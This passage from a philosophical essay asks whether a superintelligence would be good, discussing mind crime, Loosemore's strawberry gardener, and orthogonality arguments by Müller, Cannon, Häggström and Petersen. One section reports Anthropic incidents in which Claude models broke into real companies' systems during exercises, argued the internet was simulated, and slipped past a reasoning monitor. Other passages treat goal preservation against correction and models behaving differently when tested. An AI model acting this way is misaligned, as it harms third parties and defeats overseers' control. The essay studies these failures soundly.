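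This is a serious challenge to Pearce, because it describes something besides felt concern that could protect the villagers. But Rawls deliberately kept his idea of a person free of controversial claims about the mind, so it can't settle whether a machine with no feelings grasps why drowning is bad. The test with simulated votes would also be less convincing for a superintelligence, which would be very good at recognising tests. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. They suggest that researchers could also look inside the system to check whether its choices depend on the principles.

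They don't expect machines to develop the moral powers on their own, and think engineers would probably have to build them in. Their argument therefore gives no reason to expect that a planner with a good simulation of the valley would come to care about justice. It shows only that a lack of feelings wouldn't prevent it.

### When the simulation does harm

Running a simulation is also an action, and it may have consequences of its own. If the simulated villagers can suffer, then the planner causes suffering whenever it simulates the flood. Suppose it runs 1,000 versions, and all 300 villagers drown in each. That makes 300,000 simulated drownings before construction begins. The planner might then decide to build the dam upstream and spare the real village, but the simulated villagers would already have suffered.

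Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of his 2014 book, gives the example of an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. The AI might do this just to make a good forecast, without any cruelty or even interest in their suffering.

Whether simulated people could suffer depends partly on how the simulation works. Arbital's article *Mindcrime* compares simulating a person to modelling an aeroplane. A rough model might include only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but a model good enough for engineers has to simulate the air flowing over the wings. As the predictions improve, the calculation looks more like a plane in flight. The best model of a person might likewise work enough like a human mind to be conscious. The article adds that even a model covering a range of possible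 people, rather than copying one exactly, might be conscious.

A machine might be able to predict people without running conscious models of them. In the 2013 exchange, Yudkowsky illustrated this with a Goodstein sequence, a list of whole numbers that can grow extremely large but always reaches zero. A program that immediately prints zero gives the same final answer as one that works through the entire sequence. Similarly, the planner might learn, without simulating anyone's fear, that people run uphill from a flood. But Yudkowsky thought a paperclip maximiser would quite likely run conscious models anyway, since it would have no reason to avoid them.

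Such a machine would contain the experience of suffering, but that experience would not influence its decisions. A simulated villager might know exactly what drowning is like, while the part of the planner that chooses where to build the dam receives only the number of people who drowned. This is a problem for the idea that access to experience would make a superintelligence kind.

Pearce would deny that the simulated villagers feel anything, because he thinks ordinary digital computers can't be conscious in any significant way. If he is right, the simulation involves no mind crime, but it also leaves out what drowning is like. People who think a sufficiently detailed simulation would include this have to accept that running it may make someone experience drowning. To predict all the consequences of its actions, a planner would have to know which of its own models could suffer, and it couldn't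 safely find out by running them.

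## Does knowing that an outcome is unwanted stop a system from causing it?

Suppose the engineers in the valley asked the planner for as much electricity as possible and didn't mention the village because it never occurred to them that they had to. A planner with good concepts of people and promises would know that the engineers wanted the villagers to live, and would say so if asked. It seems strange that a machine could know this and still open the gates.

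### The singularity paradox

Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, gave this puzzle its name. The paradox is that people fear superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". ("Singularity" is another name for the intelligence explosion that Good described.)

Yampolskiy gives the example of a superintelligence ordered to make all people happy. Anyone given this order would think of health, money, loving relationships and new kinds of entertainment. Yampolskiy lists other ways to carry it out, including forced lobotomies, surgery that fixes a permanent smile on every face, and a daily cocktail of drugs. Killing everyone would also satisfy the order, because no unhappy people would remain. He thinks the machine would pick the fastest method or the one that uses the fewest resources, and concludes that it lacks common sense.

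Yampolskiy treats the paradox as a danger and reviews ways to deal with it, from limiting the power of computer chips to raising robots like children. Others, like Pinker, think the paradox makes such stories self-refuting.

Someone could test whether the machine lacks common sense by asking it what the person who gave the order would think of the lobotomies. If it predicts delight, it understands people very badly, and they could probably outwit it. If it predicts that the person would be horrified, it has the common sense it seemed to lack, and we still have to explain why this prediction had no effect on what it did.

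### A gardener with a flamethrower

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that no superintelligence could behave like the nanny of the title. The nanny is an AI that has the goal of maximising human happiness and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. We would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

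He blames the nanny's behaviour on an assumption about its design, which he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A machine that follows this doctrine can be unsure about many things and attach probabilities to its conclusions. But once it has concluded that the drip is the best plan, no evidence will make it consider that its reasoning might be wrong.

In an online discussion of the paper, he gave a simpler example. A superintelligent gardener's goal is to pick some strawberries, and its planning system concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The gardener knows that the strawberries will be smears of charcoal when they reach the kitchen, and it can hear the people there protesting. It also understands its own design well enough to know that bad programming produced the plan and will make it carry the plan out anyway.

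Loosemore thinks a superintelligence in this position would contradict itself. It would know that its probabilities might be wrong, that its abstract concepts had vague boundaries, and that it had stopped searching for plans before considering them all. Yet it would act as if its planning system never made mistakes. He predicts that such a machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to remove it.

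The new design would be what Loosemore calls a "swarm relaxation intelligence", in which a huge number of small elements keep adjusting to one another until together they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. A gardener of this kind would try to pick strawberries, but it would also give some weight to keeping them edible, not burning down the shed and not making the cook scream. Using the flamethrower would satisfy the first constraint and violate the rest. No single statement would contain the whole goal, so one badly written line of code couldn't ruin everything. Loosemore adds that people, about seven billion of them at the time, already had minds of this kind, while nobody had built a rigid, logical machine that came close to human ability.

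### Whose mistake is it?

The gardener sounds stupid mainly because of the charcoal. If its goal is to supply strawberries that people can eat, the flamethrower is a bad way to achieve it. More intelligence would correct this, so Loosemore is right that a superintelligence would not persist with the plan.

But the engineers may have given the gardener a different goal from the one they intended. Suppose they wrote a scoring rule called "strawberries picked", which adds a point whenever a strawberry is no longer on its plant. Using the flamethrower would earn the maximum score within seconds. Anyone who reads the code can tell from the rule's name what the engineers hoped to measure, but the program would work the same way if they had called it "bananas". A superintelligent gardener that read its own code would discover that the engineers had made a mistake, but it would not have to conclude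 that it was making one itself.

The same distinction applies to an older dispute that Loosemore describes. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal depends on a neural network trained to recognise smiling human faces. If the network also responded to tiny pictures of smiles, the AI might fill the galaxy with them. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, objected that an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny picture from a human face. It surely could, but if the network that scored its plans gave the pictures high scores, the AI would still make them for that reason, knowing that they were only pictures.

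According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply to Loosemore, Yudkowsky thinks the nanny would listen to protests and understand both that nobody wanted the drip and that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake. He does not think it would be certain of its conclusions, but he thinks it would carry on anyway because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers wanted. People who hold this view often compare such a machine to a genie that knows exactly what the wisher meant but grants the wish in some other way because it doesn't care.

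People also ignore the purposes behind their own desires. Humans desire sex because the desire led their ancestors to have children, but people who learn this do not feel obliged to give up contraception. Evolution has no intentions, but parents do, and their children can also understand those intentions without following them. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family farm may understand exactly what they hoped for and still become a dentist.

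Loosemore anticipates this reply. He imagines the programmers telling the nanny that a design error has made it act against their intentions, and observes that the scenario requires the nanny to answer "I don't care". He thinks this is absurd, while his opponents think it accurately describes the machine they fear. They seem to be right that the answer involves no contradiction, since a machine can know both that its programmers did not want it to do something and that it is going to do it.

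### Telling a machine to do what we mean

Even if a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, giving it the goal of doing what they mean would be difficult, because they have to specify that goal before the superintelligence exists to help them. It will probably start as a simpler system that does not yet understand much, with whatever goal its makers managed to specify. If they get the specification slightly wrong, the superintelligence that this system grows into will understand the error better than they do and have no reason to correct it.

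Loosemore suggests a safeguard he calls "checking code", a part of the program that compares the machine's goals with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had also liked this idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do this best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds this baffling, and asks why a machine that is supposed to check with the programmers before it acts would rewire their brains before checking.

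Loosemore and Yudkowsky seem to have different machines in mind. Loosemore's machine must ask before doing anything and must accept the answer. Rewiring a brain is an action, so the rule forbids it without permission. Yudkowsky's machine tries to increase approval. If honest improvements to the code would satisfy the programmers 90% of the time and rewiring their brains would satisfy them every time, it chooses the rewiring. Loosemore's rule is safer, but the machine still decides how to word the question. For example, a nanny that asked, "May I make everyone much happier than they are now?" might well get permission for the drip without having mentioned it.

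Language models have weakened the argument about timing, that a machine has to get its goals before it can understand them. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns a great deal about what people mean by "happy" or "strawberry". They then train it to follow instructions. Because the model gets much of its understanding before most of its goals, the developers can try to make it care about something it already understands. They may not succeed, because this later training rewards whatever passes the tests and satisfies the examiners, which is not always what the developers meant.

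### A gardener that listens

Loosemore's point about design survives in a more modest form, because engineers could build a machine for which protests matter. Suppose a gardener's goal is to do what the cook wants, and it treats its interpretation of the order as a guess. It begins 90% confident that the cook wants the strawberry plants cleared as fast as possible, and 10% confident that the cook wants strawberries to eat. When it picks up the flamethrower, the cook screams. Say that a cook who wanted strawberries would scream 99% of the time, and one who wanted the plants cleared would scream 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the cook wants strawberries is now

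$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.99}{0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.92$$

The gardener puts the flamethrower down. A second gardener, whose goal is to clear the plants regardless of what the cook wants, hears the same scream, does the same calculation, and also becomes 92% confident that the cook wants strawberries. But it can use this information only to predict that the cook will try to take the flamethrower away.

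The two gardeners are equally good at interpreting screams. The second is a bad design, which engineers would be foolish to choose if they could build the first, but its intelligence doesn't rule it out. Loosemore's claim that the second gardener would repair itself is only partly convincing. It would have good reason to stop being overconfident about facts, because false beliefs would make it worse at clearing plants. But it would judge a change to its goal by the goal it already had, as Bostrom argued, so it would have reason not to start caring about the cook, since it would then clear fewer plants.

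One of Loosemore's reasons for a machine to doubt itself does concern goals. Abstract concepts have vague boundaries, so a machine that aims at human happiness has to decide whether people on a dopamine drip are happy, and it might decide wrongly. If its goal is happiness as people ordinarily mean it, their protests are evidence that it has made a mistake. But if its goal is a high reading on a dopamine sensor, the goal isn't vague, so the protests don't help clarify it.

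A machine that weighs many constraints could still be unsafe, because it might give the wrong ones too much weight. Loosemore cites the world's seven billion people as examples of such systems, and people often do things they know others don't want.

Today's language models are closer to his swarm than to his rigid logician. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside them instead of giving them a written list of goals, and what they do depends heavily on context. Their behavior is therefore some evidence of whether knowing that an outcome is unwanted would stop a swarm-like system from causing it.

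### Models that broke into real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find a secret belonging to a fictional target. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration error.

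After looking more closely at the incidents, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. In July, when it disclosed three of the incidents, it had roughly taken the view that they were simple failures of knowledge.

It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, and the model used what it learned from one of them to enter a company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as an elaborate simulation. When security companies' scanners detected the code, the model took the scanners for part of the exercise.

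Anthropic's researchers showed the evidence from this session to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its steps. It could recognise that the evidence was real but mostly did not while working on the task.

The researchers also replayed the session from just before the model committed to the plan, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model noted that it might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went on acting outside the exercise in about 45%, the same as without the new evidence. It gave up its original route only when told outright that it was dealing with the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

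In one exchange, the researchers asked the model how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. They asked why it was going ahead when it had said it would not take this step if the target were real. It replied that 5% had been a lazy hedge, that the true figure was 1 or 2% at most, and that the step it was taking was not the harmful one.

Even the lower figure might have been a reason to stop. Suppose that finishing the exercise is worth 1 unit and that attacking a real company does 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 5 units if there is a 5% chance that the company is real, and 2 units if the chance is 2%. Both exceed the value of finishing, so a system that gave the harm this much weight would stop in either case. Claude Mythos 5 seldom stopped, even when it had admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing. It stopped or did less in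 only 7% of those cases, and in 56% it went back to insisting that everything was simulated.

Knowing the rules also seemed to have less effect on the model's behavior after only a few steps. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a reminder to leave alone any system that its task did not name. That fell to 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder, although nobody had withdrawn the instruction.

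An unreleased research model was more careful. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a sealed copy. Later it recognised the name of a real company among its targets and stopped attacking that company. Knowledge seems to have produced restraint here, but it may have been luck. When the researchers replayed the session from that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. When they added a statement to its reasoning saying that the situation was real, it backed off every time.

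They also asked this model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 cases. In 210 of those 225, it then carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by limiting what it did.

The models' situation may have made all this worse. The research model's assigned target shut down partway through the exercise. When the researchers told the model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it did so every time within a few steps of discovering the problem. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up after accidentally cutting off its own target, but the command to do so failed. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's computer.

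### Knowing that the company was real

Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to knowing what it was doing. It came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and in its reasoning it described the website and the users as real. It downloaded the users' data anyway and apparently deleted an account. When Anthropic's researchers asked it at various points whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time.

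The system also answered yes 75% of the time when the researchers asked whether it had permission. It seems to have assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. When they asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not allowed. The researchers then replayed part of the session, adding different pieces of information.

| Information added | Only read pages or data | Scanned, altered data or tried to get past controls |
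|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company was a long-established business | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A message to the model prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unwanted made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none, probably because the model already believed it. Knowing that people did not want something therefore usually did stop this model when the evidence was too clear to miss. The model had not looked for that evidence, and its reasoning considered whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays.

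None of these models behaved quite like a genie that doesn't care about its victims. They had some restraint, because a blunt statement that the victims were real or had refused put them off. But when the facts were less clear, biased reasoning led them to decide that there was probably no victim to worry about, so the restraint didn't take effect.

The models used a great deal of context to explain away the signs that they were doing harm. Loosemore would have predicted instead that they would follow a rigid chain of logic to a conclusion they were unable to question. His checking code could fail as the models did. Anthropic tested a monitoring system that reads a model's reasoning and looks for sabotage and serious recklessness. It missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because it too concluded from the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated.

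It is hard to be sure how much the models knew, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influence it. Anthropic's tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words found weak signs that Claude Mythos 5 had doubts it never wrote down, but their output is sometimes false. The replays also began partway through sessions, often after the model had already done something wrong, which may have encouraged it to continue. Other AI models did most of the grading.

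### Would a more intelligent model stop?

Anthropic later built a simulation of the Claude Mythos 5 incident and tested newer models in it. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of the three, so greater ability does not seem to make the problem worse.

Greater intelligence does not explain all of the improvement, however. When the researchers had nine models, old and new, take over the original session at the moment of commitment, Claude Mythos 5 was the most likely to go ahead, even compared with older models. Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found that more training aimed at good behaviour reduced such reasoning, and thinks this may explain part of the improvement. If so, the newer models are more restrained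 partly because their developers trained them to be, not only because they know more.

A superintelligence would probably not mistake the internet for a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 did, because doing so despite so much evidence is bad reasoning. How it then behaved would depend on whether it had any restraint to begin with. A superintelligent version of Claude Opus 4.7 might see at once that it had no permission and stop, while a superintelligence that cared only about finding the secret information would see the same thing and cover its tracks.

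Experiments on these models can't show which of the two to expect, because Anthropic had trained all of them to avoid causing harm. But they are evidence against the simple view that a system able to work out what people want will therefore respect it. Claude Mythos 5 could recognise real systems and say that attacking them would be wrong, yet it attacked them. This example from 2026 does not prove that a mind far beyond any human could still know an outcome is unwanted and cause it anyway.

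Tests may also become less informative as models improve. In the simulated version of the incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for the real world. As with the simulated votes on justice, a superintelligence could pass such a test without showing how it would treat a real village.

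Someone who thinks a superintelligence would be good can also object that all these experiments test the wrong kind of knowledge. A planner can store the fact that the villagers don't want to drown just as it stores the depth of the river. Knowing that it would be wrong to drown them, or that electricity is not worth their lives, might affect a mind differently. We can't settle this from the models' statements about right and wrong, because those may only be predictions of what people would say.

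## Would a superintelligence be able to question its own final goals?

The planner would have to ask whether its own final goal was a good one to conclude that electricity is not worth the villagers' lives. People sometimes question their final goals. For example, a man who has spent forty years getting rich may wonder what the money is for and start giving it away. If a superintelligence is better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, it should also be better at questioning its final goals.

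In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) use this thought to argue against what they call the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Its two premises are the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. If a machine that nobody can control could have any goal, it could have one that leads to human extinction.

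### Two meanings of "intelligence"

People expect to lose control of a superintelligence because they picture a mind like a human's but much better at everything. Müller and Cannon therefore think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first and instrumental intelligence in the second. Combining the premises is then like arguing that a white piano must be easy to carry because it is light in colour and light things are easy to carry.

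Müller and Cannon argue that even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would hold for only part of a superintelligence's mind, and the rest might still reject the goal.

They also try using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, someone has to explain why a machine that can think about anything people can would never reconsider its goals. A person raised to count grains of sand could reconsider and stop. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the machine would be dangerous. Programs already play Go far better than any human but have no information about the world beyond the board.

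Müller and Cannon say that a badly designed instrumental AI could do enormous damage, and that they may have missed a better argument for the risk of extinction.

### The foot soldier and the general

To become dangerous, a Go program would have to do what Müller and Cannon call widening the frame. A frame is the set of things that count as relevant to a problem. An adult playing chess with a young child widens the frame by remembering that they are both supposed to be enjoying themselves, and may let the child win.

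They compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier may be very resourceful, but his problem is always how to follow his orders and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think the soldier needs only instrumental intelligence, while the general needs general intelligence.

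Stories about dangerous AI seem to require a general intelligence. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro describes a computer whose goal is to play chess as well as possible. It works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and it may then consider killing everyone who could interfere. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason about things outside the game, such as its electricity supply, would not also ask whether chess is worth all this.

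The army comparison supports them less than it first seems to. The general gives up a battle to win the war, so she changes an instrumental goal and keeps her final one. She could also ask whether the war is worth winning, but she can be an excellent general without doing so. Similarly, the chess computer that takes an interest in power stations considers much more of the world than before, but only as a means to better chess.

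### What could a Go machine think?

Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo, and list fourteen thoughts it might have. They say that in the standard argument four of these are accessible to the machine and ten are not, and that the line between the two groups is arbitrary. The table paraphrases nine of the fourteen.

| Supposedly accessible | Supposedly not accessible |
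|---|---|
| I could win by robbing a bank and bribing my opponent | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
| I can't win if someone turns me off | Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal |
| Dominating the world would improve my chances | Dominating the world might cause suffering and violate people's rights |
| I should kill everyone, because that would help me win | Killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal |
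| | Some things are more important than my winning at Go |

Another supposedly inaccessible thought is "I am responsible for my actions". This could mean that the machine's actions cause certain results, which the machine must know in order to plan. It could also mean that people will blame the machine for what it does, which is a useful prediction. Or it could mean that the machine would deserve the blame, and only this third meaning has no obvious connection with winning at Go.

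Other thoughts on the list mix prediction and judgement in the same way. AlphaGo+++ would surely know that stabbing people hurts them, whether or not it concluded that it should avoid doing so. It would also have a practical reason to prefer consistent goals, because a machine with inconsistent goals would waste effort undoing its own work. So Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence would have many of these thoughts, but the thoughts about what is worth doing are the difficult ones.

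### Thinking a thought and believing it

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), pointing out that "accessible" is ambiguous. A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Every thought on the list is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because humans can consider them all and a superintelligence can consider anything humans can.

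Strong accessibility is different, because greater intelligence can make a thought harder to believe. Häggström's example is the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which a very intelligent machine will not conclude because it is false. He argues that AlphaGo+++ might reject "killing all humans has negative utility" for the same reason. If utility means the number of Go games it wins, and killing everyone would leave that number unchanged, then killing everyone has zero utility.

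This is correct, but it changes the meaning of the claim. People who say that killing everyone would be bad don't mean that it would lower a machine's score at Go. Häggström therefore considers other meanings, such as that the killing would break more of the Ten Commandments or leave the world with less pleasure minus suffering. He thinks the machine could discover that such claims were true and still answer that it cares about Go. Whether "bad" has some further meaning that would motivate any sufficiently intelligent mind depends on whether moral realism and internalism are true.

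Müller and Cannon suggest that people who fear AI could save the orthogonality thesis by holding that no goal is better than any other. Reflecting on goals would then be pointless for any mind. But Müller and Cannon think anyone who holds this view could call extinction a risk only by the standards of their own ethics, and could not even discuss whether those standards were better than someone else's. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical of moral realism, yet says he argues about the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

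### One game to save everyone

In a LessWrong discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offered a thought experiment about the fourteen thoughts. Suppose a woman knows for certain that someone locked all of humanity in secret prisons last night and connected her to a lifelike simulation. The people she now meets are characters with no consciousness. She is playing white in a game of Go inside the simulation. If white wins, everyone goes free, and if black wins, everyone, including her children, will be tortured forever.

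Byrnes goes through the list from her point of view. She would happily bribe the character playing black. She would protect her own life, because nobody else would play for white, and she would kill anyone who might help black. She would care about honour and promises only as far as her reputation affected the game. If someone told her that some things were more important than winning at Go, she would wonder what they could possibly be.

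The woman can reason about ethics as well as anyone, yet she accepts and rejects nearly the same thoughts as AlphaGo+++. This is a good answer to the objection that the line between accepted and rejected thoughts is arbitrary. The line mostly separates thoughts that help with winning from thoughts that don't, and anyone who cared only about winning would draw it in roughly the same place.

However, the woman has an excellent reason for caring so much about Go, and AlphaGo+++ has none. Arbital's story about aliens who pay for paperclips has the same weakness. Byrnes invented the prisons only to help people imagine caring about nothing except Go. He thinks a machine could answer every question about suffering correctly and still have no interest in suffering. That seems possible, but the thought experiment doesn't show that the machine would stay uninterested if it questioned its goal.

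Byrnes also pointed out that the machine might question its goal too late. It could destroy all life, fill the galaxies with computers and prove every theorem about Go, and only then, 30 million years later, notice that Go didn't matter. He does not expect this to happen, but the possibility means that even if every superintelligence would eventually give up a pointless goal, humans might not survive long enough to benefit.

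### Judging a new goal by the old one

Müller and Cannon mention four ways in which a generally intelligent machine might keep acting on a terrible goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or it might be able to but never do so. It might reflect without ever revising them, or revise them and fail to act on the new ones.

Häggström holds that a superintelligence would be able to question its final goals, because by definition it can reason about anything people can. He also rules out the possibility that it would change its goal but fail to act on the new one. In AI research, a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve, so a machine that kept making paperclips would not have changed its goal. He is unsure how often a superintelligence would reflect on its goals. Humans seem to do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a more intelligent mind would do it even more,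 but it may depend on the mind's design. His main claim is that such reflection would rarely or never change a final goal, except in special situations such as a threat from a more powerful machine.

Bostrom argues that an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it has now, so it tends to protect its final goals. He calls this tendency "goal-content integrity". Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make 10²⁰ paperclips if it keeps its goal. If it switches to preserving ecosystems, it expects to make only a million paperclips but save a million species. After the switch, it would judge the switch to be good. But it has to decide beforehand, when it gives no value to species, so it would keep its goal.

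In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung defends the orthogonality thesis by arguing that it allows that a superintelligence may be able to reflect on its final goals but not want to. On this account, a superintelligence could question its goal but would find no reason to change it.

### Is it irrational to let a goal go?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never failed to pursue a goal she had,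 because she worked towards the goal on the first day and no longer had it when she stopped painting on the second.

A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue at that moment, and pressing the button is a necessary means to this. Another commenter puts the disagreement in terms of what an agent tries to maximise. Leaving out probabilities, it could be either of these:

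$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$. $V_0$ scores that state by the goal the agent has now, and $V_t$ scores it by the goal the agent will have at that time. If Marian maximises the sum on the left, an unfinished wall tomorrow is a loss, whatever she wants by then. It is no loss under the sum on the right once she no longer has her current goal. But an agent that maximised the sum on the right would also have a strange reason to rewrite itself, because it could get a perfect score by adopting a goal that is always satisfied, such as the existence of at least one atom.

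Southan and colleagues claim only that it would not be irrational for an agent to abandon a goal. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and they do not claim that a superintelligence would abandon its goals.

People have desires of both kinds. A smoker might gladly take a pill that removed the craving for cigarettes, but few parents would take one that made them stop caring about their children. A machine that wants there to be paperclips, whatever it wants later, has a goal like the parents' and would protect it. Goal-content integrity therefore depends on what kind of goal a machine has as well as its intelligence. This is a reason to doubt that every superintelligence must protect its goals, but not to expect that one with a dangerous goal would drop it.

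### The circularity in Häggström's reply

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence couldn't rise above its narrow interest in paperclips and see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, rather than to maximise paperclips.

With this answer, no change of heart could count as a change of final goal. If a banker became a monk, one could always say that the banker had wanted a worthwhile life all along and had found a better means to it. Häggström concedes "a bit of circularity" in his answer. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of the theory he is defending.

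He also suggests that all intelligence may be instrumental, because he finds it hard to think of any part of it that wouldn't serve some goal. If so, Müller and Cannon's two meanings of "intelligence" are the same. His suggestion seems right for the abilities a machine would need to escape human control, such as engineering, strategy and persuasion. But an ability can serve a goal and also change it. A speechwriter who studies the arguments for a cause to earn a fee may come to believe in it. A paperclip maximiser that studied ethics to persuade people could also come to change its goals, unless its design prevented the arguments from affecting them.

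Häggström thinks humans change their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want. He compares a superintelligence to a heroin addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for the next dose and knows exactly what he wants. Dung suggests that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise either. The comparison with drives is only partly convincing, because hunger strikers refuse to eat even when they are hungry. Both replies also assume that a superintelligence would know exactly what its final goal was.

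### Petersen on working out what one wants

The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks this assumption is probably false. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he argues that even "maximise paperclips" is far too vague for a programmer to write down in full. It leaves open whether staples count, whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or would snap at first use, and whether something is still a paperclip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. A superintelligence would have to learn the details of its goal for itself.

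It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal, because learning requires a standard for recognizing mistakes. If a machine has such a standard, meeting it seems to be the machine's real final goal. If it has none, any change to its goal is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't change what people want unless they already want something else.

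He suggests that the standard could be coherence, meaning how well the machine's beliefs and goals fit together. Coherence is too formal to be a goal itself, but it can still rule out some goals. For example, a machine can't coherently aim to make paperclips from a material it believes doesn't exist. People seem to do something similar when they try to work out what they really want. When Scrooge, the miser in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, comes to prefer good cheer to money, it is hard to say whether he has a new final goal or a better idea of what happiness is.

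Petersen next argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's pleasure-seeker, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. In Street's version, a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her present and future selves are so opposed that she hardly seems to be one agent.

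For software, the line between one's future self and someone else is blurred, because a program can copy itself, merge memories with another program or move to a new machine. Their shared goal connects these versions. Petersen thinks a coherent superintelligence would treat its successors' goals as continuous with its own, and would treat its designers' goals the same way. If it were told to make paperclips, it would ask what its designers wanted them for, and make useful ones. The designers' goals are entangled with other people's, so it would try to reconcile everyone's. He thinks this process plausibly is ethical reasoning.

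The argument is weakest when it extends from the machine's successors back to its makers. A machine has a reason to care what its successors will do, because they will determine how many paperclips there are. It has no similar reason to adopt its makers' purposes, even if it understands them perfectly. Even the goal of making useful paperclips might not be friendly, since the machine could fill the world with people who do nothing but clip paper. Coherence doesn't guarantee good goals. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

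The argument is more successful against goal-content integrity. A machine that is still working out its goal has no finished goal to protect, so its conclusions about what is worth wanting could influence what that goal becomes. But engineers might be able to specify a simple goal completely, such as making as many objects as possible of a certain alloy, shape and size. Petersen accepts that a superintelligence with such a goal would be very dangerous and that his argument wouldn't apply to it.

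Even Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be extremely ethical at only about 30%. An argument made of plausible steps can easily have a probability this low. If it had six steps, each with an 80% chance of being right given the earlier ones, the chance that all six were right would be 26%.

### Railton on learning ethics and everything else

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) explores the idea that learning about the world and learning to respond to ethical considerations have a common basis. If they do, engineers could not build a complete general intelligence and then choose whether to add ethics. A machine without ethics would probably be worse at solving other problems too.

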